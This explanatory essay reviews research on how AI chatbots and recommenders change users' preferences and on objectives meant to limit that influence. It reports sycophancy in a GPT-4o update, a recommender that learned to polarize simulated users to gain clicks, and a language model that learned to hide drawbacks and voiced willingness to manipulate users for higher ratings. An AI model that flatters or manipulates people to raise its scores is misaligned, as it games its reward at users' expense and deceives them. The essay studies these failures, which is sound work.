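In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot using the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from Meta AI. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts and combined it with existing reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, they randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot, with at least a million prompts for each.

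| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The version with the most weight on hearts also sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. This is the kind of behaviour to expect from single-step scoring. Training a chatbot to collect as many hearts as possible over weeks of use usually wouldn't reward it for cutting conversations short.

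The best-known case of flattery is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the user ratings had probably made the problem worse, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies.

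This is good evidence that a deployed model became more sycophantic, but weaker evidence about why. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed memory and the freshness of the data, and OpenAI didn't say how much of the effect came from user ratings.

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. A trial that measures whether users like a model is unlikely to reveal a fault that they like, and OpenAI's release process had no test specifically for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

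Sycophancy can also grow within a conversation, without further training. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) compares single replies with longer exchanges in which the model gets feedback and reconsiders its work. Sycophancy increased in the longer exchanges, and more capable models sometimes shifted further towards the user's view. The paper suggests that the ability to track what a user wants becomes a liability in such exchanges.

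### Changes in what people want

Neither Meta nor OpenAI reported whether users' preferences changed. Other researchers have measured how talking to a chatbot changes volunteers' preferences, but they used chatbots that had finished training. Their experiments therefore can't show what a chatbot would learn from people it has changed.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day study conducted with OpenAI. The researchers asked people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose to talk with an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk with a human. They could choose both.

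| Topics | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Among all 981 participants analyzed, the share who would choose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Conversation topics were randomly assigned, so they probably caused the differences between groups. But the study had no group without AI. In addition, 2,539 people had originally enrolled, so those who stayed may not be typical. Participants only reported their preferences, and Shi and colleagues didn't observe whom they later turned to or whether the shift lasted beyond the study.

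A much shorter exposure also affected people's choice of partner. In two further experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The conversation affected even the choices of people who had first asked for the kind of partner they weren't assigned.

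This may not be a change in taste. After talking to the AI, people thought it was more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected, so some may have changed their choice only because they had learned what it could do. This still counts as influence, because a preference state includes beliefs, but many people would welcome a change that came from better information.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of flattery more directly in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a chatbot instructed to affirm their views, one instructed to stay neutral, one instructed to challenge them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

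Most people remained more inclined to ask friends and family for advice than to ask an AI. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the affirming one narrowed this gap by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. People who used it were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 points against 5.70). Both effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The affirming chatbot had no significant effect on how much time people spent with others, how understood they felt by other people, or their intellectual humility.

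Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Training on these choices would have favoured the chatbot that also shifted people's preferences. The shift would then be a side effect of giving people what they liked at the time, as it is under single-step scoring.

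*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial in which 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice. One version of the chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another had information from a survey, and the third had no information about the user. Whichever version people had, their views of the AI's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly because they used it repeatedly. Personalization did affect how people sought advice and shared information. The paper also describes an earlier randomized trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which access to past conversations did not make a chatbot more appealing or affect users' social and emotional health, although users were more likely to see it as a friend.

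These studies are about whom people turn to and how they feel about it. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues is more relevant to political opinions, but it doesn't show that changing users' views helped the algorithm achieve its objective.

### Changing people to raise later scores

To show that a system has learned to change people for the sake of its score, researchers must show that people change, that the changed people give higher scores, and that the training responded to this. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) turn this into a definition in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. A recommender exploits *user tampering* if the same training would have taught it to act differently in at least one situation in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences.

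Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation in which this could happen. A recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one after another, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earns 1 point for each click. Each user's chance of clicking depends on the source. For example, a strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts tends to rise, up to a limit of 75%. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users. They based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to the other side on social media can make people more polarized.

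Showing a right-wing post therefore loses the recommender about 0.3 clicks at first, but it makes the user more likely to click on later left-wing posts. Suppose seven right-wing posts are enough to raise the chance of a click on a left-wing post to 75%. The recommender loses 2.1 clicks on those seven posts, then gains an extra 0.35 clicks from each left-wing post that follows. Six left-wing posts make up the loss, and each one after that adds a net gain.

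Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender with Q-learning on five kinds of simulated user. With left-wing users, it showed centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed what the user liked. It then showed mostly right-wing posts for another quarter, although the user rarely clicked on them, and mostly left-wing posts for the remaining half. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it behaved the same way with users it had not been trained on. Centrist users could not become polarized in the simulation, and the recommender showed them what they already preferred. It therefore probably showed the other users opposing posts because of the effect on their later clicks.

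The recommender gained little from polarizing users. A simple alternative, which picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with the most successful one, earned about as many clicks. It may have polarized some users by chance, but not systematically. Q-learning still learned the polarizing strategy each time the researchers retrained it. A system can therefore learn to change people even when it gains little by doing so.

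The simulation doesn't show whether real recommenders do this. Its users become polarized according to a rule the researchers wrote, while real users respond in more varied and less predictable ways. The researchers also used basic Q-learning because it reliably finds the best strategy in a problem this small, but large recommenders need methods without that guarantee.

Williams and colleagues found something similar with language models in a fourth setting, in which simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead and so raised its later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is unrealistic. Few people enjoy their first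 cigarette enough to rate a chatbot more highly for recommending it.

When the filtered booking model talked users out of travelling, its replies also pushed them to change what they wanted. A user who no longer wants a ticket has less reason to complain about a failed booking. That could improve the rating of the same reply, so the behaviour need not involve planning.

In these experiments, conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, which would give a model more opportunity to change someone first and benefit later. They found no significant increase in harmful behaviour. This is only weak evidence against long-range influence, because training on the longer conversations was unstable and they concluded that their method did not optimize well enough over that many turns.

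Williams and colleagues had a trained model reason privately before replying to users seeking help. It nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes while expressing a willingness to manipulate them for their own good, and it rarely gave openly harmful reasons. This reasoning may not reveal the model's motives, because the model had not reasoned this way during training and what a language model writes before answering may not reflect how it reaches the answer. The training can favour manipulation whether or not the model ever describes it as such.

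Studies of real people have so far shown little sign that a chatbot would get higher scores by changing its users. Over the three weeks of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, users of the affirming chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, but their other ratings of each conversation, such as how helpful it was and how good they felt afterwards, stayed about the same or fell slightly. If a developer had scored the chatbot by those other ratings, its scores would have been no higher at the end than at the start. Users might still have come back more often, which would matter to a developer who counts visits.

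Developers do care about longer-term outcomes. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they predict whether people keep using Meta AI. New users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point larger share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Han and colleagues suggest that future work optimize for retention, engagement and trust. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could reduce flattery that people later regret, just as a longer horizon can discourage clickbait. But it would also bring the training closer to the real-time total, which creates an incentive to change people.

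## Ways to limit influence while still serving present preferences

Shortening an agent's horizon doesn't reliably stop it from changing people, so researchers have proposed limiting its influence directly. Most proposals compare the person with who they would have been if the agent had done nothing. This requires a definition of inaction, and for a feed or a chatbot that definition is partly a matter of choice.

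### Forbidding influence altogether

Carroll and colleagues propose an agent that still maximizes the real-time total, but only among policies that leave the person's preferences to develop as they would under inaction:

maximize E[ Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t) ]

subject to P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop).

The agent is still scored each day by the person's preferences on that day, but it can no longer raise its total score by changing those preferences. Alice's assistant can look for cheaper vegetables, and if she changes her mind for her own reasons, it can act on her new preferences.

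In the example with content of varying strength, this means the assistant has to serve strength 0 until the last step. It can then serve 0.5, because the definition of influence ignores any later change in taste. The assistant earns a total of 0.25 over twenty servings.

Since even a change of belief counts as influence, the assistant can't tell Alice anything that matters to her choices unless she would have learned it anyway. It also can't prevent harmful developments, such as Alice starting to drink heavily, if they would have happened without it. A designer could allow small departures from the natural evolution, but would then need a way to measure them.

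### Penalizing shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* develops such a measure. It uses records of what users chose in the past to train a model that predicts how their preferences would change under a new recommender. It then judges the items they would pick by three sets of preferences: the ones they have at the time (u_t), the ones they started with (u₀), and the ones they would have developed with random recommendations (u_t^rnd), which stand in for having no recommender. If r_t(u) is the value of the item chosen at step t under preferences u, the recommender maximizes the expected sum of

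r_t(u_t) + ν₁ r_t(u₀) + ν₂ r_t(u_t^rnd),

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty. An item that appeals only to the changed user does well on the first term and badly on the others.

The paper tests this on simulated users who choose more predictably when they have certain preferences, which gives a recommender a reason to move them there. With equal weights on the three terms, the results were:

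| Recommender | Value by preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but from items that the original users would have valued at about zero. The penalty reduced that engagement by about 30%. The rise in the sum is less informative than it looks, because that sum was the penalized recommenders' objective.

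A real platform can't observe preferences, so the paper also trained a recommender on the learned model alone. It scored 15.52 on the users' true preferences, close to the 16.05 in the table. The learned model worked less well as a warning system. It ranked the long-horizon recommenders correctly, but it rated the unpenalized one in the table at 8.91 instead of 6.33, and its largest errors were overestimates of the systems it was meant to flag.

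The penalty would also stop the drift in the content example. The initial and natural tastes are both 0 there, so with a total weight ν on the two extra terms, a single-step assistant maximizes

a − (a − θ)² + ν(a − a²).

With a penalty weight of ν = 2, the best serving is 0.5 + θ/3. The servings rise from 0.5 to 0.67 and 0.72 and level off at 0.75, whereas without the penalty they reach 10 after twenty steps. In general, they level off at (1 + ν)/(2ν), which is 5.5 for a weight of 0.1.

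But the same formula would stop the beginner runner at 0.75, because the penalty depends on how far her preferences have moved, not on whether the change is good for her. The paper accepts this drawback. It lists some shifts that seem safe and treats all others as suspect, while acknowledging that the list is incomplete. It also warns that an agent scored only by initial preferences would actively try to keep people as they are.

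### Scoring by the person who would have existed

The third term in that sum can also serve as an objective by itself, which Carroll and colleagues call natural-shift scoring. The agent maximizes

E[ Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(s_t, a_t) ].

The inner sum averages over the preferences the person might have had at step t under inaction. If Alice would have come to like spicy food anyway, the assistant starts serving it at about the time she would have. It gains nothing by speeding up the change, because the score doesn't use her actual preferences. In the content example, the agent serves 0.5 every time.

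Farquhar and colleagues give a more general version with *path-specific objectives*. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately, as a person's political views may be. They then score the agent as if the delicate part had developed by default while everything else responded to its actions.

They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates the value of the short way as if the person were still there, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. It responds to changes in the delicate part of the world but has no reason to cause them.

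Farquhar and colleagues show that several other proposals fit this pattern, including decoupled approval and current-reward-function optimization, which fixes the reward function at its present value. A path-specific objective cuts the causal path that runs from the agent's action through the delicate part to the agent's reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can't intentionally change that part without such a path.

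When an agent acts over more than one step, no experiment can measure the required score directly, because the score combines what happens when the agent acts with the preferences the person would have had if it had not acted. Nobody can observe both, so developers need a simulation or a rule of thumb for how preferences usually develop.

Natural-shift scoring can lead to bad results even when its estimate is perfect. If the assistant does nothing, Derek never becomes a poet and never loses his ambition, so the assistant scores well by encouraging him. An assistant that plans by his present preferences makes the same mistake but stops once he is miserable. Under natural-shift scoring, the assistant continues, because its score depends on the preferences of a Derek who never found out what a poet's life is like. For the same reason, it keeps serving clickbait to users who no longer trust it.

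The objective also does not prevent side effects, so it is safe only if the delicate part of the world is stable enough for them to be harmless. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, where people become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but much of the drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people the same topics, which is enough to change their interests.

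Farquhar and colleagues describe how this could happen even with political opinions, which they suggest may be fairly stable. The content someone finds most interesting, given their present outlook, might happen to be the content that would radicalize them.

### Requiring every self to agree

Instead of removing influence, Carroll and colleagues' last proposal allows it when all of a person's possible selves approve. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total for policy π when a single preference state θ scores every step. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

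EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ,

where a preference state is reachable if some policy could bring it about. Their objective, *ParetoUD*, asks for a policy that passes this test and is also Pareto efficient, which means that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another.

Each self compares only its own scores, so nobody has to decide whether a believer's 100 is worth more than the original Bob's 10. The test also protects a person whose two selves both want the agent to hold back. It sometimes lets the agent change people, though. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an assistant could talk them into either. The cook prefers cooking and the teacher prefers teaching, but every possible Taylor thinks staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career.

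Giving every reachable self a veto is a strong requirement, though. In the content example, nothing prevents the assistant from serving content of negative strength, so negative tastes are reachable. Compared with inaction, a self with taste θ values a series of servings at

Σ (a_k − a_k²) + 2θ Σ a_k.

If the strengths add up to anything but 0, this is negative for some θ. If they add up to 0, it equals −Σ a_k², which is negative unless every strength is 0. ParetoUD therefore allows only inaction. If selves with tastes below 0 were ignored, the assistant could serve any fixed strength from 0.5 to 1. The selves who object have tastes that the person will never have unless the assistant deliberately produces them. More generally, the more ways an agent can change someone, the more selves can veto what it does.

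In Charlie's case, the test seems too weak. ParetoUD allows the assistant to make him anxious about dehydration, because every possible Charlie would rather he drank two units of water a day than one. The anxiety doesn't count against the plan that causes it, because the calm Charlie's scores don't cover becoming anxious and an anxious Charlie counts his anxiety equally under both plans.

### Why inaction so often wins

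Carroll and colleagues work out what each objective recommends in five of their examples:

| Example | Real-time total with influence forbidden | Natural-shift scoring | ParetoUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and conspiracy videos | Inaction | Inaction | Inaction |
| Derek's ambition to be a poet | Inaction | Encourage him | Inaction |
| News or clickbait | News, which counts as inaction | Clickbait | News, which counts as inaction |
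| Diana and the personal trainer | Inaction | Inaction | Inaction |
| Charlie and dehydration | Inaction | Make him anxious | Make him anxious |

Forbidding influence leads to inaction in all five examples, and ParetoUD leads to it in four, partly because the examples are so simple. Bob's app can only show him a conspiracy video or do nothing, whereas an assistant that also books train tickets would have plenty of work that no self objects to.

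But the same thing can happen in richer settings. Inaction always passes ParetoUD's test because it is as good as itself. Any other policy needs every self to agree, and a special objective is needed only when the selves disagree. Kanwal and Tran expect that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, designers might ask whether they should build the system at all.

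That advice is reasonable for an app that shows conspiracy videos, but much less so for a tutor or a therapist, whose job is to change people. A pupil who finds novels boring could veto the reading that would teach her to enjoy them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot whose user at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served his initial preferences would encourage those patterns. ParetoUD would stop the chatbot from encouraging them if a healthier self would object, but it would also stop the chatbot from challenging them while his present self objects. If the designer forbids influence altogether, the chatbot can't even teach him something that would change his view.

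Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health services deliberately shape what people want, and that many people consider this part of their job. Bioethicists distinguish a patient's autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness. Such judgements depend on where a preference came from, which none of the four objectives accounts for except by comparison with inaction.

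### When an earlier instruction may bind a later self

A patient can also tell a therapist at the start to keep challenging them even when they resist. The therapist then has permission that doesn't require the patient to agree at every point in time. Alice did something similar when she asked her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. In *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling describes people who foresee a decision, know they will make it differently when the time comes, and would settle it now and rule out a change of mind if they could.

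The standard example of self-binding is Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In the lecture *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. In the story, they have good reason to trust the earlier one. He predicted what he would ask for and when, he explained why they should refuse, and the danger ends once the ship has passed the island. Alice also predicted her request, but her danger has no such end, and she may change her mind for many reasons besides temptation.

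Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) examines why people bind themselves. Its first chapter, *Ulysses Revisited*, observes that people normally want more options rather than fewer. A request to have an option taken away is therefore a sign that someone expects to misuse it. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, also discusses the traditional view that people make such requests when calm to guard against what they might do in a heated moment.

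But people aren't always calmer at the earlier moment. Elster notes that people sometimes commit themselves to anger to get their way. Alice might have made her first request in a panic after a frightening blood test, and her second after a month of calm thought. An assistant that always sides with the earlier self would hold her to the request she made in a panic.

Elster also came to think that self-binding explains less about constitutions than he once believed, because in politics people mostly try to bind others. Even Ulysses restricted his rowers as well as himself, by putting wax in their ears. Likewise, if Alice's insurer sets up an assistant to refuse her orders, nobody should describe the refusals as her own commitment.

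How much a refusal restricts Alice also matters. She asked her assistant not to order fast food for her, but she can still order it herself. The assistant can reasonably keep to that instruction even if it is unclear whether her earlier or later self is right, because her later self loses only some convenience. An assistant that controls her bank card and blocks the purchase comes much closer to taking the choice away from her, and would need a stronger justification.

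### Preferences about one's own preferences

Alice's preferences about her own wishes may justify the refusal better. If she wants a burger on Friday but would still rather not want burgers, she still agrees with the rule she favored on Monday and has changed her mind only about what to eat. Refusing then serves one of her present preferences, so the assistant doesn't have to choose between her Monday and Friday selves.

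Carroll and colleagues describe a theory by George (2001) that judges changes in people's tastes by such *second-order preferences*. One objection is that these can change too, so judging them would require third-order preferences, and so on. George replies that second-order preferences change less often, and that a judgement is still possible as long as they don't change in step with the first-order ones. This works for a smoker who keeps wishing she didn't crave cigarettes. It probably doesn't work for Bob, because a convinced believer is likely to be glad he believes.

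To record such wishes directly, Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the DR-MDP so that people can also score changes in their own preferences. The score would then be R_θ(s, a, s′, θ′), where θ′ is the next preference state. The calm Charlie could give a low score to becoming anxious, and under ParetoUD he could then veto the plan. However, as with Parfit's nobleman, the agent would again have a reason to influence people's preferences.

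Kanwal and Tran use these *meta-preferences* as limits instead of goals. Their agent maximizes its estimate of a person's well-being, but only among policies that stay within set limits. One of these concerns conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, such as momentary wants and lasting values:

Σ_{t=0}^{T} γ^t D_coh(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε_coh.

Here D_coh is high when the layers recommend incompatible actions, γ gives later conflicts less weight, and ε_coh is the most conflict the designer will tolerate. Another constraint limits how much the person would regret the whole course of events, judged by their preferences at the end.

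Either limit, used alone, would allow some of the changes it is meant to prevent. An assistant could reduce the conflict between Alice's cravings and her concern for her health by talking her out of the concern. And Bob doesn't regret his conversion once he believes. Kanwal and Tran intend their limits to work together, and they also want to restrict manipulation directly. So far they have sketched this approach but not tested it, and someone would still have to measure each quantity and decide how much to tolerate.

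### What if the instruction was a mistake?

The main objection to advance commitments is that they preserve mistakes. Suppose Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when he installed the app. If the app serves his initial preferences, it keeps showing him conspiracy videos, and if he stops believing, it tries to restore his beliefs. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They add that asking him again periodically may not help, because the app has kept him a believer and he will give the same answer.

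An expiry date on an instruction limits how long a mistake can last. Alice could give her instruction for three months and then decide whether to renew it. But if the assistant has spent those months praising her discipline, her renewal is partly a result of that praise. Her decision would be better evidence of what she wants if she made it after a few weeks without the assistant, or after talking it over with someone else.

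A waiting period helps separate a passing wish from a change of mind. Under a two-day rule, the assistant would refuse the burger on Friday but drop the whole instruction on Sunday if Alice still wanted it to. She would then be deciding when she wasn't about to eat a burger, much as Strotz recommended.

Research on moral judgements gives another reason to ask twice. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues had 404 people decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. When shown the same pair of patients again, people changed their answer about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow considered changes and ignore those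 caused by tiredness or inattention, but that choices alone don't reveal why someone changed their answer.

Deciding between strangers is different from deciding what to eat, but Alice's answers are probably somewhat unstable too. If one answer in ten were a random slip, two slips in a row would happen only once in a hundred. Her first instruction could be a slip as easily as her later request, so the assistant should also ask her to confirm the instruction before treating it as binding. A waiting period, like Strotz's suggestion, doesn't protect Bob once he is a believer.

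Alice can also say in advance what would release the assistant from the rule, such as advice from her doctor. Relaxing the diet on the doctor's advice is then part of what she wants now, so an assistant that foresees the change no longer has a reason to keep her away from the doctor. But she can't foresee every good reason for changing her mind, so she also needs a way out that doesn't depend on the assistant's agreement, which could be repeating the request after the waiting period.
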